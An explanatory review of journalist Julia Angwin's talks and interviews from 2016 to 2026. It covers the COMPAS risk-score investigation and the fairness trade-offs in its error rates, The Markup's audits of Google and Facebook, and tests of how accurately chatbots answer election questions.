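# Julia Angwin's talks and interviews on algorithms and AI, 2016–2026

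## Talks on criminal risk scores and forgiveness, 2016–2018

Julia Angwin is an American investigative journalist who tests commercial software from the outside for error and bias. Her best-known investigation, "Machine Bias", published in May 2016, examined software that gives criminal defendants a risk score from 1 to 10, estimating the chance that they will commit another crime. She kept returning to it in her talks over the next two and a half years.

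In a Columbia Law School keynote, *Journalism for an Open Source World* (2018), Angwin recalled that she studied mathematics at the University of Chicago and had a job waiting at Hewlett-Packard when she decided to try journalism for a while. She said she was not much of a programmer, but she knew what computers could and could not do, and newsrooms were short of people who did. She reported for the Wall Street Journal from 2000 to 2013, shared a Pulitzer Prize there in 2003 for coverage of corporate corruption, and then led a team investigating online privacy. One of the team's stories showed that Google was using code in ads to get around the Safari browser's cookie blocker. Google paid a $22 million fine, which Angwin said equaled five hours of its revenue. She then joined ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, and in 2018 co-founded another, The Markup, which she left in February 2023. She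 launched a third, Proof News, in 2024.

Angwin's method is the algorithm audit, which tests an automated system without access to its code by collecting its outputs and checking them for error or bias. At Columbia, a questioner asked whether open-source software would make such systems easier to understand, and Angwin doubted it. She said the power in machine learning lies in the training data, which companies guard as a competitive advantage, so "auditing outcomes" was about the only way to examine these systems. An audit can show that a system makes more mistakes about one group than another, but it is much less able to explain why.

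### The "Machine Bias" investigation

The software was COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a product of the for-profit company Northpointe. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the scores come from 137 questions. Defendants answer some, and staff fill in the others from criminal records. The questions include whether one of the defendant's parents was ever sent to jail, how many of the defendant's friends take drugs illegally, and whether a hungry person has a right to steal. None of them is about race. Angwin told the public radio programme On the Media, in WNYC Studios' *Criminal Mind Calculator*, that she wanted a story of national scope and that only two vendors, one of them Northpointe, sold such scores across the country.

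ProPublica chose Broward County, Florida, because it is a large jurisdiction that uses COMPAS to help decide whom to release before trial, and because Florida has strong open-records laws. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which Angwin wrote with Jeff Larson, Surya Mattu and Lauren Kirchner, describes the method. The sheriff's office released scores for all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014. The team kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and matched them to county criminal records by name and date of birth. It checked 400 random cases and found that 3.75% were matched incorrectly. To compare errors, the team also dropped anyone it could not follow for two years, which left 7,214 people.

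ProPublica defined reoffending as a new arrest for a misdemeanour or felony within two years, excluding traffic tickets and missed court dates. It took the two-year window from Northpointe's guide for practitioners. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high, and ProPublica treated medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending. The false positive rate is the share labelled medium or high risk among people who did not reoffend, and the false negative rate is the share labelled low risk among people who did.

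| ProPublica's Broward County sample | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those labelled medium or high | 63% | 59% |

Longer criminal records could explain a gap like this, so the team also fitted a regression, which estimates the effect of race with prior crimes, age, sex, type of charge and later reoffending held constant. It found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score. The 45% applies to the model's reference case, a man between 25 and 45 with no prior offences who was charged with a felony and did not reoffend. Based on the published coefficients, his chance of a medium or high score is about 18% if he is white and 26% if he is Black. When the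 team counted only high scores as predictions of reoffending, the disparity in false positives grew from almost double to triple.

Marketplace's *Full interview* (2016), a radio conversation with Angwin two days after publication, introduced COMPAS as "only 61 percent accurate in predicting future crime". The 61% is the share of people labelled medium or high risk who then reoffended, which statisticians call the positive predictive value (PPV). It is misleading as a measure of overall accuracy because it leaves out everyone COMPAS correctly labelled low risk. With them included, COMPAS classified 4,716 of the 7,214 people correctly, or 65%, which is still unimpressive for a tool that helps decide who is jailed.

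The 20% figure for violent crime needs even more care. On WNYC Studios' programme, Angwin called the violence score "only 20 percent accurate" and compared it with the 53% success rate of the psychologists who once made such forecasts. But only about 11% of the people in that part of the Broward analysis reoffended violently, so a group in which 20% did had nearly twice the average rate. Without knowing how common violence was among the psychologists' patients, one cannot say which forecast was better.

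Angwin rounded the other numbers when speaking. She usually gave the accuracy as "about 60 percent" and said that COMPAS was "twice as likely" to make each kind of mistake. The true ratio is 1.9 for false positives, which is close to double, but 1.7 for false negatives. On the radio she also gave one defendant's score as 10 out of 10, where the article has 8. These differences don't change the finding.

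At the International Journalism Festival in Perugia in April 2018, Angwin said that the score was 60% accurate for both races and that the other 40% was "wrong in completely different ways", according to *What journalists can do to hold algorithms to account*. This version is wrong because the 40% left over from a PPV of 60% consists entirely of false positives. Her point does hold if one counts all of COMPAS's errors, since false positives made up 60% of its errors about Black defendants and 43% of its errors about white defendants.

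### "Quantifying Forgiveness"

Angwin's website has an entry for a talk at the *Justice Codes Symposium* (2016), posted that October, but it gives only the title. The argument she built on the investigation is easier to follow from 2017. That October, she spoke at MozFest, the Mozilla Foundation's festival, about what algorithms had taught her about forgiveness. She discussed the theme with Joi Ito at MIT on 16 February 2018, in MIT Media Lab's *Quantifying Forgiveness* (2018), and returned to it at the Strata Data Conference in New York that September. Recordings of both 2018 talks exist. O'Reilly's *Quantifying forgiveness* (2018) is a short extract from the New York keynote, and the full version is on its learning platform.

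The abstract for these talks opens with her thesis that algorithms are "increasingly arbiters of forgiveness." Its three examples are who gets out of jail, what people pay for car insurance, and which neighbourhoods fill up with cars because a mapping algorithm sent them there.

The idea of forgiveness fits jail decisions best. A judge who releases a defendant places some trust in a person who may not deserve it, and a low score makes that easier. ProPublica's article opened with two cases. Brisha Borden, who was 18 and Black, took a child's bicycle and scooter from the street and dropped them when the child's mother came running. Vernon Prater, who was 41 and white, shoplifted $86 worth of tools after serving five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. COMPAS scored Borden 8 and Prater 3. Two years later she had no new charges and he was in prison for breaking into a warehouse.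 In Angwin's terms, the software had forgiven Prater. The false negative rates show the same disparity across a larger group, with low scores for 48% of white reoffenders and 28% of Black reoffenders. The two cases alone would not prove it, since reporters can find a reversed pair in any large set of imperfect predictions.

Judges made the sentencing decisions, but the scores could influence them. In Wisconsin, a judge who had seen Paul Zilly's scores threw out a plea deal for a year in county jail and gave him two years in prison for stealing a lawnmower and some tools. Northpointe's founder, Tim Brennan, testified on appeal that he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing. The judge then cut the term to 18 months and said he would probably have given that sentence originally if he had not had the score. Another Wisconsin defendant, Eric Loomis, argued that using a secret formula at sentencing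 violated his right to due process, but the state's Supreme Court ruled against him.

Careful drivers can also be penalised for their address, as Angwin described at Columbia in a talk about her study of car insurance. Most American insurers set prices partly by the zip code where a car is kept, and they justify higher prices in minority neighbourhoods by the risk there. Over 18 months, Angwin, two programmers and a researcher collected rates by zip code for the 30 largest companies and filed records requests in all 50 states for what insurers had paid out on accidents in each area. By her account, the price differences did not follow the payouts. She said many insurers ignored the findings, but California made the two companies her team had highlighted change their pricing. The comparison with payouts strengthens the study because it tests the insurers' own defence. But the study compares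 neighbourhoods, so it cannot establish what any one driver should pay.

The mapping example doesn't fit the usual meaning of "forgiveness" well, because the residents of a suddenly busy street haven't done anything that needs forgiving. Like Borden, they were burdened by a system nobody consulted them about, and that complaint is more about power than mercy.

In her talk in Perugia, given by Skype, Angwin said, "In the criminal risk score case, there hasn't been much change." Most places that had used the score still used it, she said, although computer scientists were now discussing how to build a better one. She did not expect companies to open their systems to scrutiny unless governments forced them to. She advised journalists to audit decisions and thought they could teach themselves enough to do it, starting with database queries and collecting data from websites.

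"Machine Bias" was more successful as a model for journalism than at bringing about reform. A data journalism class at Columbia Journalism School, *Algorithmic Accountability and Discrimination*, analysed it as possibly the most famous piece of its kind. Catherine D'Ignazio, co-author with Lauren Klein of *Data Feminism*, interviewed Angwin for MIT about machine bias, privacy and journalism's role in accountability. In her introduction to the interview, *5 questions on data and accountability with Julia Angwin*, D'Ignazio treats the investigation as proof that data are never "raw", because unequal social relations produce them. COMPAS illustrates this well because it does not ask about race. Brennan told ProPublica that poverty, joblessness and social marginalisation can all correlate with race, and that leaving them out makes a score less accurate.

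### Whether the error rates "could be balanced"

Northpointe rejected the analysis before it appeared, in a letter that ProPublica quoted, and published a report defending COMPAS that July. The company argued that the score predicted reoffending about equally well for Black and white defendants. ProPublica's own tables support this. Among people labelled medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. COMPAS also ranked the risk of two random defendants of the same race correctly about 62% of the time, for either race.

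The two sides were measuring different things. A speaker in UVA Law's *Artificial-Intelligence-panel* explained that predictive accuracy starts from the score and measures how well it matches reality, while error rate balance starts from reality and measures how well the score captures it. A judge looking at a score needs to know how likely that person is to reoffend, but a defendant who would not have reoffended cares about the chance of being wrongly labeled.

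When Angwin heard this objection at MIT, she called it "a semantic argument", according to *Justified Algorithmic Forgiveness?* (2018), an account of the talk by the data-science company Domino. She said Northpointe had picked a definition of fairness that produced unequal errors, and that it made no sense to be relaxed about false positives in criminal justice, because due process exists to secure a "default to innocence". At Columbia in November, she said the error rates "were unbalanced and they could be balanced", and that Northpointe had chosen not to count balanced error rates as part of fairness.

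Could they? Two mathematical results bear on the question. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan showed in 2016 that a risk score cannot, in general, both mean the same thing for two groups and treat them alike in its errors. The exceptions are perfect prediction and groups that reoffend at the same rate. Alexandra Chouldechova reached a similar conclusion for simple high-or-low labels, using a formula that anyone can check:

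FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR is the false positive rate, FNR is the false negative rate, PPV is the share of people labelled higher risk who reoffend, and p is the share of the whole group who reoffend.

Suppose that in both groups a score has a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.35, close to COMPAS's overall figures. In a group of 1,000 people where 51% reoffend, the score correctly flags 65% of the 510 reoffenders, or about 332. Because the PPV is 0.6, those 332 are 60% of everyone flagged, so the score also flags about 221 of the 490 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 45%. In a group of 1,000 where 39% reoffend, the same steps give about 169 false positives among the 610 people who do not reoffend, or 28%. The false positive rates differ even though nobody has treated the groups differently.

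Angwin's claim is therefore true but incomplete. Error rates can be balanced, but then another measure becomes unequal. If both error rates are set at 35% for both groups, the PPV becomes 66% in the first group and 54% in the second, so a "higher risk" label no longer means the same thing for Black and white defendants. In practice, equalizing the error rates would usually require a separate cut-off for each race. If the PPV instead stays at 60% and the first group's false positive rate falls to 28%, its false negative rate rises to 60%, against 35% in the other group. Many more of the first group's reoffenders would then get a low score, and some of their future victims would be harmed as a result.

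Angwin knew about the difficulty, since Domino's reading list includes her December 2016 article with Larson, "Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable". Its omission at Columbia looks more like a habit of argument than ignorance. Angwin holds that a precise enough diagnosis makes a problem solvable, and in PBS's *Confronting Algorithms of Bigotry* (2018) her example was a menu that let Facebook advertisers exclude people by race. Facebook removed the menu, but no one can fix error rates without choosing who will be worse off.

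On the radio in 2016, Angwin had already sketched a better case for her side than the one she made at Columbia. The share who "reoffend" is the share whom police arrest again. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, then the 51% is inflated, and a score that predicts arrests equally well for both races may not predict crime equally well. ProPublica's error rates have the same problem because they are based on the same arrests. "Math can only take you so far," she told WNYC Studios' listeners, and the rest was a moral judgement. She added that she would not object to risk scores if judges saw how often the scores were wrong and defendants had a real chance to challenge them.

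Better prediction would ease the conflict because there would be fewer mistakes to distribute, but the early evidence was discouraging. In a 2018 study described by Domino, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College found that volunteers recruited online predicted reoffending as accurately and as fairly as COMPAS did. A model using only two facts about each defendant also matched COMPAS, and more sophisticated models did no better.

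## Talks and interviews on The Markup's method, 2018–2021

"Machine Bias" took Angwin, two programmers and a researcher a little over a year, and few newsrooms would pay for work at that pace. In her Columbia keynote on 2 November 2018, Angwin described the newsroom she was starting to do such work routinely. The founders had announced The Markup that September with $20 million from Craig Newmark, who founded the classified-ads site Craigslist. According to The Markup (2018), they were Angwin as editor-in-chief, her ProPublica colleague Jeff Larson as managing editor, and Sue Gardner, a former head of the Wikimedia Foundation, as executive director.

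### Hypotheses instead of breaking news

Angwin said journalists had lost their monopolies on witnessing events and publishing what they saw, a combination she called "witness plus publisher". A press pass or a travel budget used to get them into places the public couldn't go, and they had the means to publish. Now bystanders can film a police officer using pepper spray and post the video themselves. People can also fake an eyewitness account and publish that. So she wanted reporters to do more forensic work, checking whether documents and recordings are authentic, and to witness things no bystander can see, which in her own career had meant "going inside the machine".

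She also disliked the idea of "breaking" news, because it treats news as a series of events for reporters to chase. People need to know whether a city spends its budget properly, even though that is not an event. She proposed that reporters instead use the scientific method, stating a hypothesis and collecting enough data to test it. The amount of data needed depends on the claim. One secret court order, leaked by Edward Snowden, was enough to show that the US government was collecting Americans' phone records. Testing risk scores for racial bias took about 10,000 data points. She described the three interviews that reporters traditionally gather for a story as a sample of three, which is enough for some hypotheses but far too small for others.

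Angwin credited the idea to Philip Meyer, whose book *Precision Journalism* proposed it in 1973. Meyer wanted journalists to manage, process and analyse data themselves. She said most still don't because of how newsrooms are organised, though her evidence was her own career, a small sample by her own standard. In her account, a reporter does three interviews, forms a view, and then orders supporting numbers from the data desk, which she compared to a hamburger window. Often the data doesn't exist or contradicts that view. The reporter usually wins the resulting argument because the people running the newsroom are also journalists. She said programmers on the desk earn perhaps a third of their market rate, and the talented ones mostly leave within five years.

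Half of The Markup's staff would be programmers, who would work on a story from the start. The team would do some reporting before turning to the data. Angwin later said her team had spent six months reporting on risk scores before collecting any, because they first had to know what to ask. The story would give the hypothesis, the findings and their limitations, and reporters would not have to quote a Democrat against a Republican. The Markup would publish its data and code where it could, and let anyone republish its articles for free. She hoped other newsrooms would copy the model, as they had copied the statistics site FiveThirtyEight.

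The Markup would also give the company under investigation the data and code months before publication, so that it could look for errors. Angwin called this adversarial peer review. She thought it better than asking academic colleagues, who may just say "nice job", because the company has the strongest incentive to find a flaw.

A company that finds a flaw in reporters' analysis may keep quiet until the story is out, so the reporters learn nothing from its silence. The Markup faced this problem with its first big investigation, which concluded that an Allstate pricing algorithm had produced a "suckers list" of Maryland customers who would pay more for car insurance. Nieman Lab's *Big tech is watching you. Who's watching big tech?* (2020) quotes The Markup as saying that Allstate had the analysis and code from November but answered none of the detailed questions and raised no specific objection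 to the statistics. By then The Markup was also inviting outside experts to challenge its findings, which makes the review less dependent on the company's cooperation.

An audience member at Columbia asked Angwin how she would avoid creating an echo chamber. "I don't really believe in objectivity," she replied. She said her own biases would shape which questions the newsroom asked, and that she cared most about software that sorts the "deserving" poor from the "undeserving", the big platforms, and the abuse of personal data. The Markup's safeguards applied only after a question had been chosen. Its data ethics policy, for instance, ruled out p-hacking, which means trying many analyses and reporting the one that gives the desired result. A newsroom could therefore publish only accurate stories and still give a lopsided picture of an industry through its choice of questions.

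Asked about training data, Angwin said outsiders can do little except audit outcomes. She gave the example of Google's image software, which had labelled Black people as gorillas. Reading the software's code would not have revealed the cause, which she traced past the training data to the history of photography, since Kodak had chosen a particular skin tone as its ideal when developing film.

Auditing outcomes, however, usually means scraping, the automated collection of data from websites, and many sites forbid it in their terms of service. Under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, breaking those terms could sometimes be a crime. Angwin called this "an existential legal risk" for The Markup. She knew of one court ruling that favoured journalists, and she had bought a lot of insurance. Later rulings reduced this risk. The Supreme Court narrowed the act in *Van Buren v. United States* in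 2021, and a federal appeals court held in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* in 2022 that scraping public pages probably does not violate it. Companies can still sue for breach of contract.

### Removal and return, 2019

On 22 April 2019, before The Markup had published any articles, Gardner fired Angwin by email and Larson became editor-in-chief. Five of the seven newsroom staff quit in protest, according to Axios' *Behind-the-scenes turmoil at Big Tech watchdog site The Markup* (2019).

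Angwin said the dispute was about advocacy. She had already written to Newmark, in a letter printed in CJR's *The Markup ousts editor in chief Julia Angwin, prompting resignations* (2019), that Gardner wanted The Markup to be a "cause" rather than a "publication". She accused Gardner of rating job candidates higher the more negative they were about technology companies, and of urging her to run headlines such as "Facebook is a dumpster fire". Her objection was consistent with her rejection of objectivity five months earlier, because she had accepted bias only in the choice of questions, and hiring people for their hostility to technology companies goes some way towards choosing the answers. She also warned Newmark that advocacy would leave The Markup more open to legal challenges.

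She gave a more personal account in Recode's *Journalist Julia Angwin* (2019), an interview with the journalist Kara Swisher in front of a live audience in Washington, released on 26 April. In an excerpt published by Talking Biz News, Angwin said she had made "a kind of founders mistake" by recruiting Gardner without first settling their roles. A couple of weeks before Newmark's gift was due to close, Gardner said she would quit unless she became chief executive and Angwin's boss. Angwin was afraid of losing the money and agreed, on condition that she got a contract protecting her from being fired at will, but she said they "never got to it".

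Gardner and Larson denied that the mission had changed. In CJR's *Here's what happened inside The Markup* (2019), Gardner said that her spreadsheet scored candidates on many things, including experience, and that she asked about their attitude to the industry because so much technology reporting repeats press releases. She said the headline came from a discussion about being direct. Her complaint was about Angwin's management. She said that by December Angwin had hired three people when she should have hired seven, and that Angwin had spent almost a month of the first year away at conferences. Larson made a similar case in a post quoted in Roush's *New Markup editor Larson* (2019), saying that they had expected to launch in early 2019 with an editorial staff of 24 but had no stories ready by April.

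Angwin admitted to CJR that meetings were "not my favorite thing", but she regarded promoting The Markup at conferences as part of her job and said Gardner had never told her how to improve. Both sides agreed that the spreadsheet covered attitudes to technology companies, but they disagreed about whether Gardner was looking for scepticism or hostility. Their public statements don't settle that question. The delays and the quarrel over advocacy could both have been real.

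The funders' reaction mattered more than either argument. On 24 May, Newmark tweeted that Gardner and Larson were no longer with The Markup (Roush, 2019, *Angwin in talks to return to The Markup*). That August, The Markup (2019) announced that Angwin was back as editor-in-chief, with the media lawyer Nabiha Syed as president. Both would report to an independent board, so neither could dismiss the other. The site finally launched on 25 February 2020. Angwin left in 2023, and the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters took over the site the following year.

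### Measuring Google's search page

In *Julia Angwin on The Markup’s Groundbreaking Data Journalism*, an episode of the podcast Reimagining the Internet, Angwin told the internet scholar Ethan Zuckerman what The Markup had done so far. They spoke in early 2021, when the newsroom had been publishing for "almost a year".

Her main example was an audit of Google search. Business owners had told a reporter, Adrianne Jeffries, that Google had ruined them by pushing their sites down the page. The team wanted to know how much of the page Google kept for itself. According to The Markup's *How We Analyzed Google’s Search Results* (2020), the team collected trending search topics every six hours for two months, starting in November 2019, and searched for them on a simulated iPhone X in New York, which produced 15,269 usable searches. The data scientist Leon Yin then borrowed an idea from biology, where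 researchers stain a cell to make its parts visible. Software coloured each item on the page by type and measured its area in pixels.

The Markup counted links to Google's own services as Google, along with any text in Google's information boxes that didn't link elsewhere. It counted links to other websites as non-Google. It put advertisements in one separate category and AMP pages in another. Publishers write AMP pages in a format Google created, and the pages load from Google's servers. By this count, Google took up 41% of the first page of results and 62.6% of the first screen, the part a user sees before scrolling. In one in five searches, the first screen had no non-Google results.

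Google objected to the categories. It said AMP pages were links to publishers and should count as non-Google, and it made a similar complaint about "featured snippets", boxes that quote a website and link to it. The Markup recalculated the first screen under several other definitions:

| How to count the first screen | Google | Non-Google |
|---|---|---|
| The Markup's definition | 62.6% | 19.2% |
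| AMP pages count as non-Google | 62.6% | 31.3% |
| AMP pages count as Google | 74.7% | 19.2% |
| Any result with an outside link counts as non-Google | 48.7% | 33.2% |
| Only traditional links count as non-Google, only boxes as Google | 83.1% | 10.8% |

Google has the largest share in every row, so the definition affects only the size of its lead. Google's complaint about the sample is harder to answer, because trending searches are more likely than ordinary ones to bring up an information box, and only Google has the records needed to draw a random sample. The percentages describe popular searches on a phone that winter, and nobody outside the company can say how far they apply to other searches.

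Angwin told Zuckerman that 40% of the first page was Google's "own products". This is too simple, because The Markup's (2020) figure of 41% also includes "direct answers", which are often text copied from other sites. In business searches, Google's products took up 25.5% of the first page and its answers 13.2%. In entertainment searches, the figures were 31% and 11.7%. Both products and answers can reduce visits to other websites, though. The head of SpanishDict, a translation site, said it got as many as 80% of the clicks when it was the top result and 2% when Google Translate appeared above it.

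The day after publishing the audit, The Markup (2020) reported that a congressman was using it as proof that Google had built a "walled garden". Angwin told Zuckerman that a House antitrust report and several antitrust cases later cited it. However, measuring the page can't establish that users are worse off. Google argued that quick answers save people time, and even the chief executive of its rival DuckDuckGo said that consumers want them.

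### Citizen Browser

Anyone can type a query into Google, but a Facebook feed is private and different for every user. At ProPublica, Angwin had tried asking readers to install a tool that sent in the political ads they saw. Those readers were very liberal, so the tool collected mostly liberal ads. For Citizen Browser, The Markup decided to recruit a paid panel instead.

The Markup's *How We Built a Facebook Inspector* (2021) describes the system. A survey company invited a nationally representative sample of American adults, who gave their age, sex, race, location, education and politics. Those who joined installed a desktop application and logged in to Facebook through it once. One to three times a day, the application automatically opened their Facebook home page and the pages where Facebook suggests groups, and saved the code and a screenshot. Software then removed names, photos, comments,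 messages and anything else that could identify the panelists or their friends. No person saw the raw files, and the system deleted them after a month. The team analysed what was left, mainly links, news articles and recommended groups.

Angwin said the project had taken eight developers ten months and cost half a million dollars a year to run, with about 2,000 panelists. About 95% of the people approached did not complete registration, even though they were offered payment, and many distrusted an outside application on their computer. Of the panelists in December 2020, 61% had voted for Joe Biden and 28% for Donald Trump, compared with 51% and 47% of all voters. Hispanic people made up under 6% of the panel, compared with 16% of the population. This was partly because the application did not run on phones, the only internet connection in many Hispanic households.

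Angwin told Reimagining the Internet that the feeds differed more by politics than by age, sex or geography, and that for conservatives and liberals "the news that they see is entirely different." Just after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, The Markup reported that very few stories about it had reached both Trump and Biden voters in the panel.

The published evidence doesn't support the word "entirely." *How We Built a Facebook Feed Viewer* (2021) describes Split Screen, The Markup's public side-by-side display of feeds from 674 Trump voters and 1,659 Biden voters. Split Screen ranked items by how much the two groups differed, so readers saw the most divisive content first. In one example, an NPR story had appeared in the feeds of 2.7% of Biden voters and no Trump voters. With percentages that small, and only the top seven posts in each capture, many stories would also reach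 one random group of Biden voters and not another. Measuring the partisan difference therefore requires comparing the overlap between Trump and Biden voters with the overlap within each group.

Zuckerman asked how much of the difference came from Facebook's algorithm and how much from people having friends who share their politics. Angwin said she couldn't tell. Answering would have required data about each panelist's friends, which the team had deleted to protect their privacy. "We know the outcome," she said, and she hoped that publishing it would push Facebook to explain the rest. Facebook declined to comment on Split Screen.

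Citizen Browser was much better suited to checking whether Facebook had kept a promise. Facebook had said it would stop recommending political groups. The panel's data showed that it was still recommending them, and this finding didn't depend on why any particular person saw a group. Angwin suspected that Facebook was removing only groups that had labelled themselves political. She said the recommendations stopped after the story ran.

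### Housing ads and the missing regulator

Angwin's earlier tests of Facebook's advertising system had a different advantage, because she could choose the inputs. She told Zuckerman that in 2016 she came across a menu for excluding people by race. US law forbids that for housing, so she bought a housing ad that excluded Black people, and Facebook approved it. After an outcry, the company said it would build an algorithm to catch such ads. She then bought the same ad again, and Facebook still approved it.

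Angwin recalled telling Facebook that it could simply remove the option. By her account, it did so only in the summer of 2020, after fair-housing groups had continued to get discriminatory ads through and the US housing department had sued. She put the delay at five years, though it was closer to four. Her ad purchases proved that Facebook would accept an illegal ad, but they could not show how many landlords had placed one.

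Angwin thought Facebook had too much faith in its algorithms because nobody independent audited them. She didn't think journalists should have to fill that gap. "In any other industry, this would be done by a regulator," she said. A reporter covering airlines can request the aviation authority's safety records and investigate when the inspectors fail, without having to inspect the planes. Her project also faced a legal risk. Facebook had demanded that New York University researchers shut down a similar one, which collected political ads from volunteers, and she wouldn't have been surprised to get the same letter. Since October 2025, vetted researchers have had another route under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which lets them apply through a national regulator for non-public data from the largest platforms.

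When Zuckerman asked for some hope, Angwin pointed to a hiring algorithm that had learned to mark women down after Amazon trained it on its past recruits. She said Amazon had probably been sexist all along, but once the bias was in software people could inspect it and correct it: "now that it's a dial, you can turn the dial". The risk scores are harder to fix than this suggests, because balancing their error rates makes them less fair by another measure. A hiring system that penalises a CV for mentioning a women's volleyball team is easier to improve, provided someone discovers the penalty. Angwin said investigating such systems was even harder than building Citizen Browser, because private companies don't have to share their hiring algorithms.

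## Interviews on generative AI, accuracy and hype, 2024

Angwin started Proof News in early 2024 with a team of six. Its first investigation was about generative AI, systems that produce new text, images or sound. In a March interview with the Reuters Institute, *Julia Angwin fears the public sphere is about to get worse*, she said she had wanted to see whether people could trust these systems to answer basic questions about that year's US election, such as where to vote.

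### Testing answers to voters

Angwin ran the test with Alondra Nelson, a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study and a former acting director of the White House science office. In *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, Angwin, Nelson and Palta (2024) describe gathering more than 40 people at Columbia University in January 2024, including election officials from both parties, AI researchers and journalists. The questions came from election offices' FAQ pages, recent local controversies and the participants. Software sent each question to five models at once through their APIs, which developers use to build models into their own products. Teams of two to six people read the answers on a shared screen, checked the facts and voted on whether each answer was inaccurate, harmful, incomplete or biased.

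The teams fully rated 130 answers to 26 questions. Majorities judged 51% of the answers inaccurate, 40% harmful, 38% incomplete and 13% biased. OpenAI's GPT-4 did best, with 19% of its answers inaccurate. Anthropic's Claude was inaccurate nearly half the time, and Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral more than 60% of the time.

Some of the errors could have kept people from voting. Four of the five models gave Nevada voters a registration deadline weeks before the election, although the state has allowed same-day registration since 2019. Gemini responded that there was no voting precinct for a mostly Black zip code in Philadelphia. Llama 2 described a nonexistent California service called "Vote by Text" and gave instructions for registering, although no state allows voting by text. Angwin told the Reuters Institute that many of the officials had arrived worried about deepfakes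 and were shocked that ordinary written answers were wrong.

The team acknowledged that the sample was small. GPT-4's 19% is five answers out of 26, so one more mistake would have made it 23%. The raters could see which company had made each model, and the software always showed the models in the same order. The test also could not measure how many voters would ask a chatbot or act on its answers. Angwin told the Reuters Institute that a Google search would have answered most of the questions decently, but this was only her impression, because the team did not rate search results.

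Angwin gave each company its model's answers and ratings before publication, as The Markup used to do. Only Meta disputed the method. Its spokesperson called the results "meaningless" because Llama 2 was a tool for developers, and said the public would use the Meta AI chatbot, which mostly sent people to official sources. Angwin and colleagues replied that voters could use Llama 2 in other companies' apps without knowing it. That is a good reason to test Llama 2, but the results don't measure Meta AI. Angwin also blurred the distinction between model and chatbot when she told the Reuters Institute that "ChatGPT did much better", since the test had used GPT-4 through its API, not the ChatGPT app.

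Angwin hoped that publishing the differences would make companies compete. She said public pressure was "the only tool we have" because the US had chosen not to regulate them. *AI doesn't have all the answers* (Nelson and Angwin, 2024) made the same appeal to readers of the Los Angeles Times. In August 2024, Proof News' *AI Models Generate Misinformation about Presidential Candidates* reported that leading models gave misleading answers about Kamala Harris and Donald Trump 30% of the time.

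### Accuracy by the 2026 midterms

Chatbots now make far fewer mistakes about voting. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search answers in two rounds. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) put voters' questions to six models in ten states. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Page Gardner, 2026) gave results for seven chatbots and AI search tools just before the midterms.

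| Test | Systems | Inaccurate or outdated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Angwin and colleagues, January 2024 | Five models | 51% |
| States United, autumn 2025 | ChatGPT; Google AI | 8.2%; 6.9% |
| States United, early 2026 | ChatGPT; Google AI | 0%; 0% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | Six models | 12% |
| Page Gardner, October 2026 | Seven platforms | 13.9% |

The tests used different questions and definitions, which probably explains part of the fall from 51%. Angwin's raters counted anything misleading as inaccurate, while States United counted only factual errors it could verify. De la Fuente and colleagues deliberately chose states with changing or disputed rules, where mistakes are more likely. But errors also disappeared between States United's two rounds, although the second covered fewer states.

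An accurate answer can still be of little use. In States United's second round, ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor. De la Fuente and colleagues rated 71% of English answers both accurate and complete.

Web search probably accounts for much of the improvement. Angwin had said the 2024 errors arose because most models were working from data that ended in 2021 or 2022, while polling places can change at every election. De la Fuente and colleagues tested models with web search turned on, and only about a third of the answers that cited no sources were complete. Many of the remaining errors involve rules that changed recently. In 2025 a court ruled that Pennsylvania could not reject a mail ballot just because the voter had left the date off the envelope or got it wrong. Each of the six models gave the old rule in English, Spanish or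 both.

Accuracy depends heavily on the chatbot. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, while the other four models scored between 61% and 66%. Gemini had been near the bottom in 2024. Angwin had hoped for this kind of improvement, though nobody has shown that bad publicity caused it. Meta had no comparable API this time, so the researchers typed their questions into its public chatbot, the kind of product its spokesperson had wanted tested in 2024. It came last, but the different procedure makes an exact comparison with the other models unreliable. In Page Gardner's October sample, one in three of Claude's voting answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in ten of ChatGPT's. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of NPR's reporting on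 these results and on its own test.

Angwin had told the Reuters Institute that she would like to see the test repeated across neighbourhoods and languages. De la Fuente and colleagues repeated it in English and Spanish and found that 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish ones, mainly because the Spanish answers left out details a voter would need.

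Chatbots also fail more often on longer tasks. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, asked six chatbots for voter guides for addresses in every US county. The chatbots failed to give the congressional district 48% of the time, and one ChatGPT guide listed a Missouri Senate race that did not exist. Schaul and Duncan cite a survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. With that many users, chatbots can mislead more people than they did in 2024, even at a much lower error rate.

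### "Flying cars"

Angwin chose to test AI answers to election questions partly because she was frustrated by a debate she thought was "too focused on whether AI was going to kill us or not". She told the Reuters Institute that people could have that debate, but it was like discussing how to regulate flying cars "when we haven't regulated the cars that are on the roads". She wanted discussions of AI safety to focus less on theory and more on what the systems were already doing.

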